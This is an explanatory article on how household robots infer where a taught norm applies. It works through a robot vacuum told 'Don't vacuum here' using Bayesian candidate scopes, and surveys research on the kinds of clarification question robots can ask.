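# How robots use clarification questions to learn where a taught norm applies

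## What a single correction leaves undecided

Robots that share a home or workplace with people have to follow rules that manufacturers cannot install in advance, because the rules differ from one household to the next. A robot can learn many of these rules from objections, when someone says they dislike what it is doing and expects it to behave differently from then on. But objections are short, and people rarely say where else they apply. The robot can ask the person a clarification question to find out. Research on these questions belongs partly to machine learning, which provides ways to choose what to ask, and partly to human-robot interaction, which studies how people respond.

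Suppose a robot vacuum is cleaning a study when a resident trying to work at the desk says, "Don't vacuum here." The robot stops. The next day, it can't tell from those three words whether "here" meant the study or anywhere someone is trying to work. It might consider four possible rules and give each a probability (the numbers are illustrative). The right-hand columns show whether the robot may vacuum under each rule in four situations.

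| Possible rule | Probability | Study, someone working | Study, nobody working | Kitchen, someone working | Kitchen, nobody working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the study | 0.40 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Never in any room where someone is working | 0.30 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Not in the study while someone is working there | 0.20 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Never in any room | 0.10 | no | no | no | no |

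All four rules agree about the situation in which the resident spoke, so the robot cannot tell from her words which one applies. The rules disagree about other situations. For each one, the robot should calculate the probability that vacuuming is forbidden by adding up the probabilities of the rules that forbid it there. This gives 0.50 for the empty study, 0.40 for a kitchen where someone is working, and 0.10 for a kitchen where nobody is working.

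A correction is a person's objection to something the robot did or was about to do. A norm is a rule that forbids, permits or requires an action in certain situations, and those situations are its scope. Each row of the table describes a candidate scope, meaning one that fits everything the robot has heard so far.

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) set a stricter test for what counts as a norm. They define it as an instruction to do or not do an action A in a context C, and require that enough members of a community both follow it and demand that others do. Queuing to order coffee is a norm, whereas putting milk in it is a preference, because nobody demands that others do it. The distinction matters here because much of the research on robots' questions concerns preferences. A robot has the same difficulty working out C in either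 case, and Malle and colleagues doubt that instruction can ever remove it, because whatever a person says leaves the action and its conditions underspecified.

Robots can mostly follow a rule once someone spells it out. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as the controllers of a simulated household robot, with software playing the residents. In one part, the models received a family's customs for the Korean Lunar New Year as explicit rules, and the two best models passed 87% of the episodes. The researchers then reversed some of the customs, so that children came before elders at the table, and the models again passed 56 of 57 episodes they had passed before. These results cover one family's customs in a simulation, but they suggest that a robot told "Don't vacuum here" will have more trouble finding out what the rule is than following it.

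### Two ways to get the scope wrong

Overgeneralisation means applying a norm where it does not hold. Suppose the resident only wanted quiet while she was working in the study. A robot that acts on "never in the study" will also skip the room in the evenings and at weekends, and the floor will get dirty. A robot that acts on "never in any room" will not clean at all. Neither error disturbs anyone at the time, so the household may take weeks to notice, and may suspect a battery fault before it remembers a correction from the previous month.

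Undergeneralisation, failing to apply a norm where it does hold, is easier to notice than overgeneralisation. If the resident meant any room where someone is working and the robot avoids only the study, it will start up in the kitchen beside another resident's video call. Somebody then has to object again to a robot they thought already knew the rule.

A single wrong guess can make a robot apply a norm too widely in one room and too narrowly in another. The most probable candidate, "never in the study", is wrong with probability 0.60. If the true norm is "never in any room where someone is working", a robot that acts on this guess leaves the empty study dirty and disturbs the person working in the kitchen. The narrowest and widest candidates are even more likely to be wrong. "Never in the study while someone is working there" is too narrow with probability 0.80, and "never in any room" is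 too wide with probability 0.90.

### What scope can depend on

The vacuum example varies only the room and what someone in it is doing. Malle and colleagues count among the elements of a context the space, the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the role of the agent itself. Six dimensions matter most for a household robot, and published work has an example of each:

- Place: Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, that it may talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a library.
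- Time: one household rule in the LUDIUS benchmark bans loudspeakers from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., although the television may run on mute with captions.
- Object: another rule there puts a glass carafe off limits, so a robot that gets a request for water should pour it from the plastic jug.
- Person present: a resident called Theo wants a wedding slideshow kept secret from his fiancée, Aria, which makes the subject off limits when she is the one asking.
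- Activity: Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave a simulated vacuum robot a norm against talking to people while they are speaking.
- Exceptions: Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, describe a robot that may handle everything Blake owns except a favourite pencil.

Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote their robot's norms by hand in a logical notation, and the formulas already specified where each norm applied. They also argued that, because nobody could list all the relevant norms beforehand, robots would have to learn norms from ordinary language, possibly from one instruction, which is all the vacuum robot has.

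There is a little evidence that a robot should expect norms to have narrow scopes. Malle and colleagues asked people to name the things one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this finding, because the research was preliminary and dealt with prescriptions, whereas most corrections are prohibitions. The task may also have inflated the figure, since someone thinking about a jogging path will tend to name whatever is peculiar to jogging paths.

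In a single scene, several of these dimensions usually coincide, so a robot cannot tell from one correction which of them mattered. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how robots learn unstated local requirements, illustrates this with a glass of water. A robot brings the glass to someone at a table and sets it down beside a laptop, close to the table's edge. The person says, "Not there." They might object because a spill would ruin the laptop or because the glass could fall off the edge. As long as the laptop stays where it is, a rule about the laptop and a rule about the edge would both forbid that spot, so the robot could hear the same objection every day without learning which rule is right.

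Then somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table. The original spot is still near the edge but no longer near the laptop. The robot may now use the spot if the rule was about the laptop, but not if it was about the edge. The household's real rule concerns the laptop, so a robot that settled on the edge would refuse a harmless place and might well choose the middle of the table, next to the laptop. Zhang and colleagues call the set of situations that a correction should govern its "reach", which means the same as scope. The resident's work coincides with the study, as the laptop did with the edge, until she leaves the desk or someone sits down to work in another room.

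### Guessing, waiting and asking

A robot that has to act before it knows how widely a correction applies can guess the scope. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to do this. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds the laptop to the things the robot must keep clear of. It then infers a broader intention and widens the rule to electronics in general.

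Widening can be correct. In the team's simulated grid worlds, a rival method that could only add new features scored 1.00, the best possible, when the task required only a new feature, but 0.59 when it required a wider version of a feature the method already had. The researchers had fixed the correct scope of each task beforehand, so the result shows how much a method loses by being too narrow when a broad scope is correct, but not how often a broad scope is correct. The laptop remark also comes with a reason that a language model can work out, since coffee destroys electronics, whereas "Don't vacuum here" does not. If the problem was noise, the norm plausibly covers every room where someone is working, but if it was loose papers on the floor, the norm covers the study.

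For ambiguous instructions, Kim and colleagues let the robot make one low-risk attempt that it can undo, but require it to ask before doing anything hard to reverse, such as throwing an object away. Noise during someone's call is also hard to reverse, so under this rule the robot would have to ask first.

The robot can also keep to what it knows and wait for later corrections to fill in the rest. Kim and colleagues require at least two observations before their simulated robot treats something as a person's routine. For learning a norm's scope, however, a second observation helps only if it comes from a different situation. Another "Don't vacuum here" from the same desk would add no information, because all four candidates predict it. To learn more, the robot has to vacuum where the candidates disagree, and it will be corrected there only if it breaks the norm. Malle and colleagues call this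 a costly form of learning. They also point out that watching people is little help with prohibitions, since someone who obeys a prohibition typically does nothing that an observer could see.

Corrections are even worse at fixing overgeneralisation. A robot that stays out of the study all evening does nothing for anyone to object to. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the robot is told whether each action it carries out was acceptable, but it gets no feedback if it holds off. An acceptable action earns one point, an unacceptable one loses a point, and holding off scores zero. One of the correction memories they tested was very cautious, holding off on an average of 16.9 of 36 jobs when every situation was new. It made only 6.2 wrong moves per 100 jobs, against 15.1 for a standard memory that relied on the most similar past cases. But it scored lower per job, 0.41 against 0.49, because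 it passed up so many acceptable actions. The feedback was simulated and the requirements were computer-generated, but the mechanism would be the same in a real flat.

People also can't correct a robot if they don't notice what it did. *Beyond Vacuuming* (Shiokawa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 owners of robot vacuums, of whom 40% ran the robot daily and 46% ran it between 7 and 11 in the morning. The paper also cites earlier work in which owners typically ran the robot while they were away or busy with something else. If the robot cleans the empty study and nobody complains, that may mean cleaning an empty study is fine, or it may mean that nobody noticed. Not all of these homes were empty, since 86% of the respondents worked from home at least part of the time, but someone wearing headphones two rooms away will still miss most of what the robot does.

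Even when someone is around, informative cases may be rare. If someone works in the kitchen during one cleaning run a week, a robot that runs daily encounters that case about four times a month. Each time, it risks breaking that person's concentration to learn whether the norm applies.

Even attentive people let some mistakes pass. Methods for learning from corrections often treat the absence of a correction as approval, an assumption that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and were told to push it onto the right course whenever they saw fit. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay. They failed to make 11.3% of the necessary corrections when the arm was heading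 for failure in three trials out of four, and 2.8% when it was heading for failure in one out of four. These were plain errors in a sorting task, with no norm at stake, and the participants had nothing else to attend to, so a resident with a deadline would presumably let more mistakes pass.

The robot's remaining option is to ask the resident a question while they are still in the room, before it makes another mistake. The answer may settle cases that would otherwise take weeks to come up. However, the question interrupts the resident a second time, just after they complained about the first interruption.

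Ayub and Wagner drove a Pepper robot through ten locations on a university campus, covering five kinds of place, and let it ask yes/no questions about which of its six actions were permissible there. An experimenter typed the answers. Pepper chose its questions at random and could ask at most three per location. The researchers set this limit arbitrarily, thinking that people would find a longer list annoying. Within that limit, Pepper learned where it may talk loudly. But the system attached no context to a norm except the kind of place, so no answer could have taught Pepper a rule such as "not while someone is working".

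## How a robot represents the possible scopes

Pepper stores norms in a format from *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017). Each norm has the form D_C A, where A is an action, C is the context in which the norm holds, and D is a deontic operator, which marks the action as obligatory, forbidden or permissible. "Don't vacuum here" gives the robot D (forbidden) and A (vacuuming), so it still has to work out C.

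In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) write a norm's context as a list of conditions, and the norm applies only when all of them are true. When the resident objected to the vacuum, the robot was in the study and someone was working there. The norm might depend on both of these conditions, on either one alone, or on neither, which gives the four candidate scopes of the vacuum example. Each condition added to the list narrows the scope, so deleting one widens it. The number of candidates doubles with each further condition that was true at the time, so a robot that also considered the hour, the day of the week, who was speaking and whether the door was open would have 64 candidates. Exceptions and either-or conditions would add more.

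In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose that a hospital robot start with about a dozen broad contexts and split them as it learns. It might first learn to be quiet in a patient's room, and later to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medication. The later norms seem to contradict the first until the robot adds a second condition to "in a patient's room".

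Some formats let the robot leave the context blank. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) uses such a format for norms taught in English sentences. A blank can mean either that the norm holds everywhere or that the system doesn't know where it holds. A robot vacuum taught not to clean has to distinguish the two, because it should never clean if the norm holds everywhere, but should find out more if it doesn't know where the norm holds.

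### An interval for each norm

Sarathy and colleagues also attach an interval [α, β] to each norm, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The lower number, α, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the share that counts against it. The gap between them is the share that does neither. [1, 1] means that the norm certainly holds, [0, 0] that it certainly doesn't, and [0, 1] that the robot has no evidence either way. The intervals distinguish complete ignorance, [0, 1], from an evenly split community, [0.5, 0.5], whereas a single probability of 0.5 could describe either.

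To test the format, Sarathy and colleagues gave a simulated agent real people's judgements about what is allowed in pictured scenes, one person at a time. After each person's judgement, the agent took a weighted average of its old interval and the new evidence. In the survey, 42% of people said talking was allowed in a library, and everyone said it was allowed in a boardroom. The agent's final intervals for talking were [0.27, 0.64] in the library and [0.62, 1.0] in the boardroom. It had no data on drinking in the library, so that interval stayed at [0, 1].

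A second agent went through the same scenes but was unsure which room it was in when it was near the boardroom door. It counted what it saw there towards both rooms, and its interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78]. This interval is narrower than the first agent's but excludes the true figure of 42%. An agent that misjudges the context can therefore become more certain but less accurate.

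Pepper used the same intervals but became certain much faster, setting a new norm to [1, 1] after one yes or [0, 0] after one no. It changed the interval only if a later answer disagreed. Ayub and Wagner took Pepper to two libraries. In the first, the experimenter said that Pepper was not allowed to talk quietly, so the permission started at [0, 0]. In the second, the experimenter said that it was allowed, and Pepper widened the interval to [0, 0.5]. The lower number stayed at 0, so the second answer reduced the evidence against talking quietly but did not count as support for it.

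The wider interval records that the answers conflicted, but not why. People may have been studying in one library but not the other, in which case the norm was consistent and Pepper should have split "library" into two contexts. Its intervals are also independent, so an answer about libraries could not change its intervals for classrooms. Pepper can use its intervals to identify which norm it is unsure of in its current location. To ask a scope question, which is a question about where a norm applies, the robot also needs to represent different contexts for the same norm and compare them.

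### Narrowing a rule that someone stated too broadly

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* describes an ownership system, built by Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, that can change the context in which a norm applies after learning the norm. A typical rule is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which forbids the robot to throw away anything that belongs to someone. The part after "if" consists of predicates, which are properties of an object such as its owner, colour or location. The robot also keeps a separate list of cases in which a person allowed or forbade an action on a particular object. An instruction about Blake's favourite pencil would go on this list.

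The robot can apply a rule even when it is unsure of the facts. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the rule forbids throwing the wallet away to a degree of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule if that degree exceeds a threshold the user has chosen.

Tan and colleagues assume that people leave out details that the situation makes obvious. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it!" When a person states a prohibition, the robot therefore checks it against the cases on its list before adopting it:

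1. It checks whether its existing rules already cover the new one, and stops if they do.
2. It adds up the false positives, which are cases that a person allowed but the new rule would forbid. A case about which the robot is unsure counts as a fraction.
3. It tries adding conditions to the rule, keeps the versions with the fewest false positives, and tries adding further conditions to those.
4. It adopts the best version if its total is below a set threshold, and deletes any rules that have become redundant. If the total is too high, it adopts nothing.

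A robot may also receive a permission after it has adopted a rule. Suppose the vacuum has learned "never in the study" and the resident then lets it clean the study while she is out. Tan and colleagues' method would look for a narrower version of the rule that covers the permitted case and as few forbidden cases as possible, such as "in the study with nobody working". It would subtract this from the original rule, so that the vacuum is forbidden to clean only "in the study while someone is working".

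The researchers tested how well the robot could work out rules from individual cases alone, in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three owners and computer-generated permissions. When the robot knew who owned what and had permissions for every block, its rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, they predicted 78.7% correctly, against 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. But the rules it learned from so few cases often differed considerably from the real ones. Such rules can fail when the situation changes, as the rule about the table's edge did once the laptop moved.

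The method has the same problem with the vacuum. Suppose the robot starts with a ban on all vacuuming, and the only permission on its list is for the kitchen when nobody was working there. Adding either "in the study" or "someone is working" to the ban removes the false positive. Both versions score zero, so the robot can't use the score to choose between them. It adopts one anyway and keeps no record that the other scored equally well, so it has nothing to ask about.

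Tan and colleagues' robot also never makes a stated rule broader. They argue that someone who says "my stuff" almost never means everybody's stuff, because speakers don't add details they want the listener to ignore. This is usually sensible, but it would be a problem for a rule like "Don't vacuum here". If the robot took "here" to mean the study, it could narrow the rule to the study while someone is working, but it could never broaden it to any room where someone is working.

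### Keeping every candidate and weighing them

CRAFT, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for learning unstated local requirements, keeps a long list of candidate rules and gives each one a probability. The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of templates that a computer fills in with the objects and distances at a particular site. This produces about 1,800 rules per site, in five families:

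- Attribute rules depend on an object's colour or kind.
- Spatial rules pick out the nearest, farthest, leftmost or rightmost object.
- Occupancy rules require that nothing movable stands within 6, 8 or 10 cm of the target.
- Presence rules apply one requirement if a certain object is in the scene and another if it isn't.
- Composite rules apply a main requirement up to a certain distance and a spatial rule beyond it.

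Before any feedback arrives, CRAFT divides the probability equally among the families and then equally among the rules within each family. Without the equal split among families, a family with many possible distances would start with most of the probability only because it contains more rules.

The evidence that norms tend to have narrow scopes came from prescriptions, but prohibitions seem to apply more broadly. When Malle, Rosen and colleagues asked 80 people about both, 87.5% of the most frequently named prescriptions belonged to only one scene, compared with 46% of the most frequently named prohibitions. A robot that has just heard a prohibition should therefore give broad scopes a higher probability than the figures for prescriptions suggest. But the scenes were as different as a cave and a restaurant, so the survey doesn't measure how often a ban in one room of a flat also applies in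 the next.

When a verdict arrives, CRAFT updates every rule with Bayes' rule:

new w_h = (w_h × ℓ_h) ÷ (the sum of w × ℓ over all rules)

Here h is one candidate rule and w_h is its current probability. The likelihood, ℓ_h, is the probability of the verdict if h is the true rule. To find it, the robot works out h(f), the set of actions that rule h would accept given the facts f it perceives in the scene. It then checks whether the action a is in that set and compares the result with the verdict y (acceptable or not). ℓ_h is 1 − ε if they agree and ε if they disagree. Zhang and colleagues set ε, the assumed rate of wrong labels, to 0.05.

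The simulated feedback in the experiments was always correct, but the robot's perception was not. Its judgments of whether an object was present were correct about 97% of the time, and its position estimates were typically off by about 4 cm. Either kind of error can make a true rule appear to fail, so the robot should not discard a rule after one disagreement. In a home, people will also misspeak or mishear the question.

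The vacuum example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the resident tells the robot, "You may vacuum the study when it is empty."

| Candidate scope | Before | Allows vacuuming the empty study? | Before × likelihood | After | After, if answers are never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the study | 0.40 | no | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Never in any room where someone is working | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
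| Not in the study while someone is working there | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.190 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Never in any room | 0.10 | no | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.01 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.500, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. The answer about the study also raises, from 0.40 to 0.58, the probability that the robot must not vacuum in the kitchen while someone is working. This is because the answer nearly eliminated "never in the study", which would have allowed vacuuming in the kitchen. With Pepper's separate intervals, an answer about one room could not have changed the estimate for another.

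The probabilities of the two leading candidates stay in a ratio of three to two because the resident's answer fits both equally well. The candidates differ on whether the robot may vacuum a kitchen where someone is working. If the robot learns that it may not, the probability of "never in any room where someone is working" rises to 0.95.

Allowing for wrong answers also lets the robot revise its probabilities later. If the resident answered carelessly and objects the next time the robot cleans the empty study, the same calculation returns the probabilities to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A robot that treated answers as infallible would have set the probability of "never in the study" to zero, and no later evidence could raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

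Because requirements can change over time, CRAFT also moves every probability slightly back towards its starting value before each new job, by a fraction η = 0.002. If the vacuum did this and heard nothing for 100 runs after the resident's answer, its probability for "never in the study" would rise from 0.04 to about 0.11. A robot running once a day would therefore still remember most of what it learned three months earlier.

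### When the true scope is not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates that the robot has. Suppose the resident was on a call when she first objected, and the household's real norm is "never in a room where someone is on a call", which isn't one of the robot's candidates. The robot learns that the empty study is fine and that it must stay out of the kitchen, where another resident is working and on a call. It now gives "never in any room where someone is working" a probability of 0.95.

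The next day the resident is at her desk, not on a call, and tells the robot to go ahead and vacuum. All four candidates forbid this, so each has a likelihood of 0.05, and dividing by the total leaves every probability unchanged. The robot is still 95% sure of one candidate, even though the instruction is clear evidence that all four are wrong.

Before the division, the products add up to only 0.05, so the robot had given the resident's answer a 5% chance. Answers this unlikely will occur now and then because of mistakes, but if they occur repeatedly, the list is probably missing something. Tan and colleagues use a cruder test of the same kind. Their robot looks for new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with its current rules. Below that level, it assumes that its rules are right and that it may be wrong about who owns the object.

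CRAFT uses these surprises to adjust how much it relies on its grammar. It runs two other predictors alongside the grammar. The open learner uses logistic regression, which gives each perceived fact a weight for or against an action and adds up the weights. It can learn requirements that no template in the grammar expresses. The other predictor, a memory, looks up the three most similar past cases. CRAFT takes a weighted average of the three predictions, with starting weights of 0.6 for the grammar and 0.2 for each of the others. After every verdict, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor had given the verdict, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

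Suppose the three predictors have done equally well so far, so the weights are still 0.6 for the grammar, 0.2 for the memory and 0.2 for the open learner. Then a new verdict arrives. The grammar had given it a probability of 0.05 and the memory 0.5. The open learner predicted it correctly, so CRAFT credits it with 0.75. Multiplying the weights by these values gives 0.03, 0.10 and 0.15. After rescaling, this one verdict has cut the grammar's weight from 0.6 to 0.11 and raised the memory's to 0.36 and the open learner's to 0.54.

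If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in an almost identical situation, CRAFT uses that verdict instead of the average. The vacuum could therefore follow the resident's "go ahead" the next time the study looked the same, even if it had not learned the reason.

These additions helped only partly. On requirements that the researchers wrote to fall outside the grammar, CRAFT averaged 0.26 points per job in new situations, while a robot that knew the true requirement averaged 0.48. The open learner can also use only the facts that the robot perceives. If the vacuum can't tell whether someone is on a call, reweighting won't teach it the household's norm.

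A language model can suggest a fact that the robot has not been tracking. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, which widened "laptop" to "electronics", does this before widening. It has the model check whether the robot's existing features, the measurable properties the robot uses to plan, account for what the person said. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. After widening, the model checks the features one at a time and removes any that seem irrelevant.

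Splitting the work into steps made the system more reliable. Across seven kinds of simulated correction, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible, compared with 0.64 to 0.99 when the same language model rewrote the whole list of features at once. Twelve people also typed corrections in their own words and rated the system better than two rival methods at understanding their intentions. But the researchers had told them which preferences to teach, and all were common sense, such as keeping a lit candle away from paper. The researchers say the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and many household norms are both. The system also keeps only the list of features that the model selects as best, so, like Tan and colleagues' robot, it has no alternatives left to ask about.

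A language model could propose extra candidates for the robot to weigh against the answers it gets. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this when they added a small rule-writing language model as another predictor. The addition lowered the average score in new situations by 0.039 points per job and did not improve results on requirements outside the grammar. In a small trial, a much stronger model writing rules on its own beat the researchers' learner on those requirements in two sequences of jobs and tied with it in a third.

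Strong models still propose many false rules. In *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models work out norms through social interaction, only 34% of the rules GPT-5.6 Sol stated were even partly correct. The most common false rules were about zones or regions, and these made up 41% of Claude Opus 5's false rules. A robot vacuum would make the same mistake if it settled on "never in the study" when the resident's objection had nothing to do with the room.

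## Kinds of question and what their answers are worth

The table lists six forms of question the vacuum robot can ask about its four candidate scopes, with two answers the resident might give to each and the candidates that fit each answer. We assume for now that she understands the question and answers correctly.

| Form | Example | One possible answer, and what fits it | Another answer, and what fits it |
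|---|---|---|---|
| Instance question | "May I vacuum the kitchen now?" (someone is working there) | "Yes": never in the study; not in the study while someone is working there | "No": never in any room where someone is working; never in any room |
| Yes/no scope question | "Is that true in every room?" | "Yes": never in any room; perhaps also never in any room where someone is working | "No": any candidate except never in any room |
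| Feature question | "Is it because you are working?" | "Yes": both candidates that mention work | "No": never in the study; never in any room |
| Request for an example | "Can you give me an example of when I may vacuum?" | "When the kitchen's empty": every candidate except never in any room | "In here, once I've finished": both candidates that mention work |
| Choice among options | "Only in the study, or anywhere someone is working?" | "Only in the study": both candidates about the study | "Anywhere someone is working": that candidate alone |
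| Open question | "When does that apply?" | "When I'm working": both candidates that mention work | "When I'm on a call": none of the four |

An instance question is about one case, so the resident only has to decide whether she minds the robot vacuuming the kitchen now. The question "Is that true in every room?" covers more cases, but "that" is ambiguous. If the norm is "never vacuum in a room where someone is working", she could say yes, because she would object wherever she was working, or no, because vacuuming an empty kitchen is fine.

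When the robot asks for an example, the resident chooses the case, and she may choose one from which the robot learns little. If she says that vacuuming in an empty kitchen is fine, for instance, she rules out only one of the four candidate norms, because the other three allow it. An open question gives her even more freedom, which helps when the true norm is missing from the robot's list.

A multiple-choice question is quick to answer but can force a wrong answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a simulated robot that learns to avoid side effects such as breaking vases. It can ask which of two actions is safer. If both are safe, the simulated person picks one at random and the robot marks the other as unacceptable. The vacuum could learn a false prohibition the same way, so it should let the resident answer "neither".

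### Label, demonstration and feature queries

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) adapts three types of question from machine learning for robots that are learning physical skills from a person. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was correct. In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters, or what values that aspect may take. When the robot is learning a norm, an instance question corresponds to a label query, and a request for an example corresponds to a demonstration query. Most questions about scope are feature queries.

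Their first experiment examined what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four tasks with coloured blocks, circles and bins, each an abstract version of a household job such as making a sandwich. They saw two demonstrations of each task and had to ask the experimenter at least three questions. They then performed the task twice in new arrangements and could ask more questions as they worked. On average, each person asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes.

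Feature queries made up 82% of the questions, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. The researchers divided the feature queries into four kinds, which would sound like this from the vacuum:

- Does a feature matter? (28%) "Does it matter whether someone is working?"
- Does it have to have a certain value? (35%) "Does it have to be the study?"
- Can it have a certain value? (27%) "Could it be the kitchen too?"
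- What values can it have? (10%) "Which rooms does it apply to?"

People also preferred questions with short answers. Yes/no questions made up 81% of the total and open questions 13%.

The 82% partly reflects the rules of the experiment. The researchers counted any general question about an aspect of the task as a feature query. They also told participants not to ask what the tasks were for, reasoning that nobody could explain this to a robot. But the purpose of a norm often determines its scope, and "Is it because you are working?" is close to the kind of question they ruled out. The experiment therefore shows that learners ask a lot about features, but not how often they would ask for reasons if they were allowed to.

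In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. They moved its arm through each skill twice and then asked whether it had any questions. Simon asked two scripted questions per skill. It used label queries for the cereal ("Can I pour cereal like this?"), demonstration queries for the salt and feature queries for the drink ("Can I pour at different heights?"). Afterwards, the participants ranked the three types of query.

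| Type of query | Ranked smartest (of 18 people) | Ranked easiest to answer | Ranked hardest to answer | Average time to ask | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 10 | 4 | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Feature | 13 | 5 | 7 | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was statistically significant, but the differences in ease were not. Much of the extra time for answering feature queries came from a few people who did not understand the question, so the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds, close to that for label queries. Each type of query was also paired with only one skill, so the skills may explain some of the differences.

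Simon's label queries took the longest to ask because the robot had to perform the whole movement, and a bad attempt could spill the cereal. The vacuum can ask about the kitchen without starting its motor. But either robot learns from a "no", as it would from a correction, only that something was wrong, not what it was. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot could perform a skill in short segments and ask about each one. The vacuum could similarly ask about cases that differ in only one respect, such as the same room with and without someone working in it.

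### Robots that choose the kind of question

Simon followed a script, but the learner that Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova built in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* chose between the three types of question by itself. It had to recognise main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks from recorded images and simulated sensor readings. It could ask what an object was, ask for an example of a category or, once only, ask which of its 90 measured features were useful. One of the researchers answered its questions.

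The feature question helped most. In the easier of two tasks, learners that asked it at the start levelled off after about 20 questions, while learners that asked only for labels or only for examples took about 40. A learner that chose questions at random improved sharply once it happened to ask about features. Bullard and colleagues conclude that a robot should ask about features early if the person can answer. The vacuum would probably gain less, because it has far fewer than 90 features to sort through.

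The most sophisticated learner estimated how much each possible question would improve its knowledge, and asked nothing if no question would help. But its estimate left out the teacher's effort. When the objects changed slowly, 52% of its questions were requests for examples, compared with 13% for learners that followed a fixed order. People would find this tiring, since Simon's demonstration queries took about seven times as long to answer as its label queries.

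*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) assigned a cost to each type of question the robot could ask: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice between two movements and 5 for a yes/no verdict on one movement. The robot found the most informative question of each type, divided its expected information by the logarithm of its cost, and asked the question with the highest result. The logarithm shrinks the differences between costs, so although a demonstration cost four times as much as a verdict, the robot chose it over a verdict once it expected about 1.9 times as much information.

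When costs were left out, the robot first asked for a demonstration in three of four simulated problems, then mostly asked for choices. When costs were included, it asked for many more yes/no verdicts. Fitzgerald and colleagues simulated the teacher with a program that had the same reliability setting for every type of question. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), the later journal version of Anand and Saisubramanian's work, adds the chance that a person will reply in a given format, but assumes that any reply is accurate. Neither method accounts for people answering some kinds of question less reliably than others.

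### How answers go wrong

People may state a general rule and forget its exceptions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had 388 people convey their preferences or moral judgements to a language model, and tested how well the model predicted their decisions. One participant, describing which email addresses a website should accept, wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, the model predicted decisions slightly worse with these written descriptions than with no information. Li and colleagues say this may be noise, but they also point to contradictions like the .edu one. Similarly, a resident asked "Is that always true?" might think of a weekday morning and say yes, forgetting that she wants the study cleaned on Saturdays.

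People can also answer for the present moment when the robot wants to know about the future. If the vacuum asks, "Is it all right to vacuum the study when it's empty?", the resident may hear a request to start now and say, "Yes, go ahead," because a visitor is coming and she wants the floor clean, even though she normally keeps papers spread out there. This example is reasoning rather than an experimental result, and the studies here don't measure how often such misunderstandings happen. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes smart glasses through which a household robot learns about a person's belongings. Its designers guard against this misunderstanding by instructing the language model that writes the questions to distinguish a single event from a habit, and to use words like "usually" when it asks about a habit.

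Some answers come with conditions that the robot cannot use. One of Simon's teachers couldn't answer the question about pouring heights with yes or no, because "it depended". Another told Simon that it could pour cereal a certain way, but later wrote in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz report that some people saved such details for the questionnaire because they did not trust the robot to understand them. So a plain yes may leave out a condition. People volunteer more when they expect to be understood. When Li and colleagues gave participants yes/no questions and a free text box, some answered "Sometimes" or added a reason. If the resident says, "Yes, unless I'm on a call," and the vacuum records only the yes, it will undergeneralise the norm at her next call.

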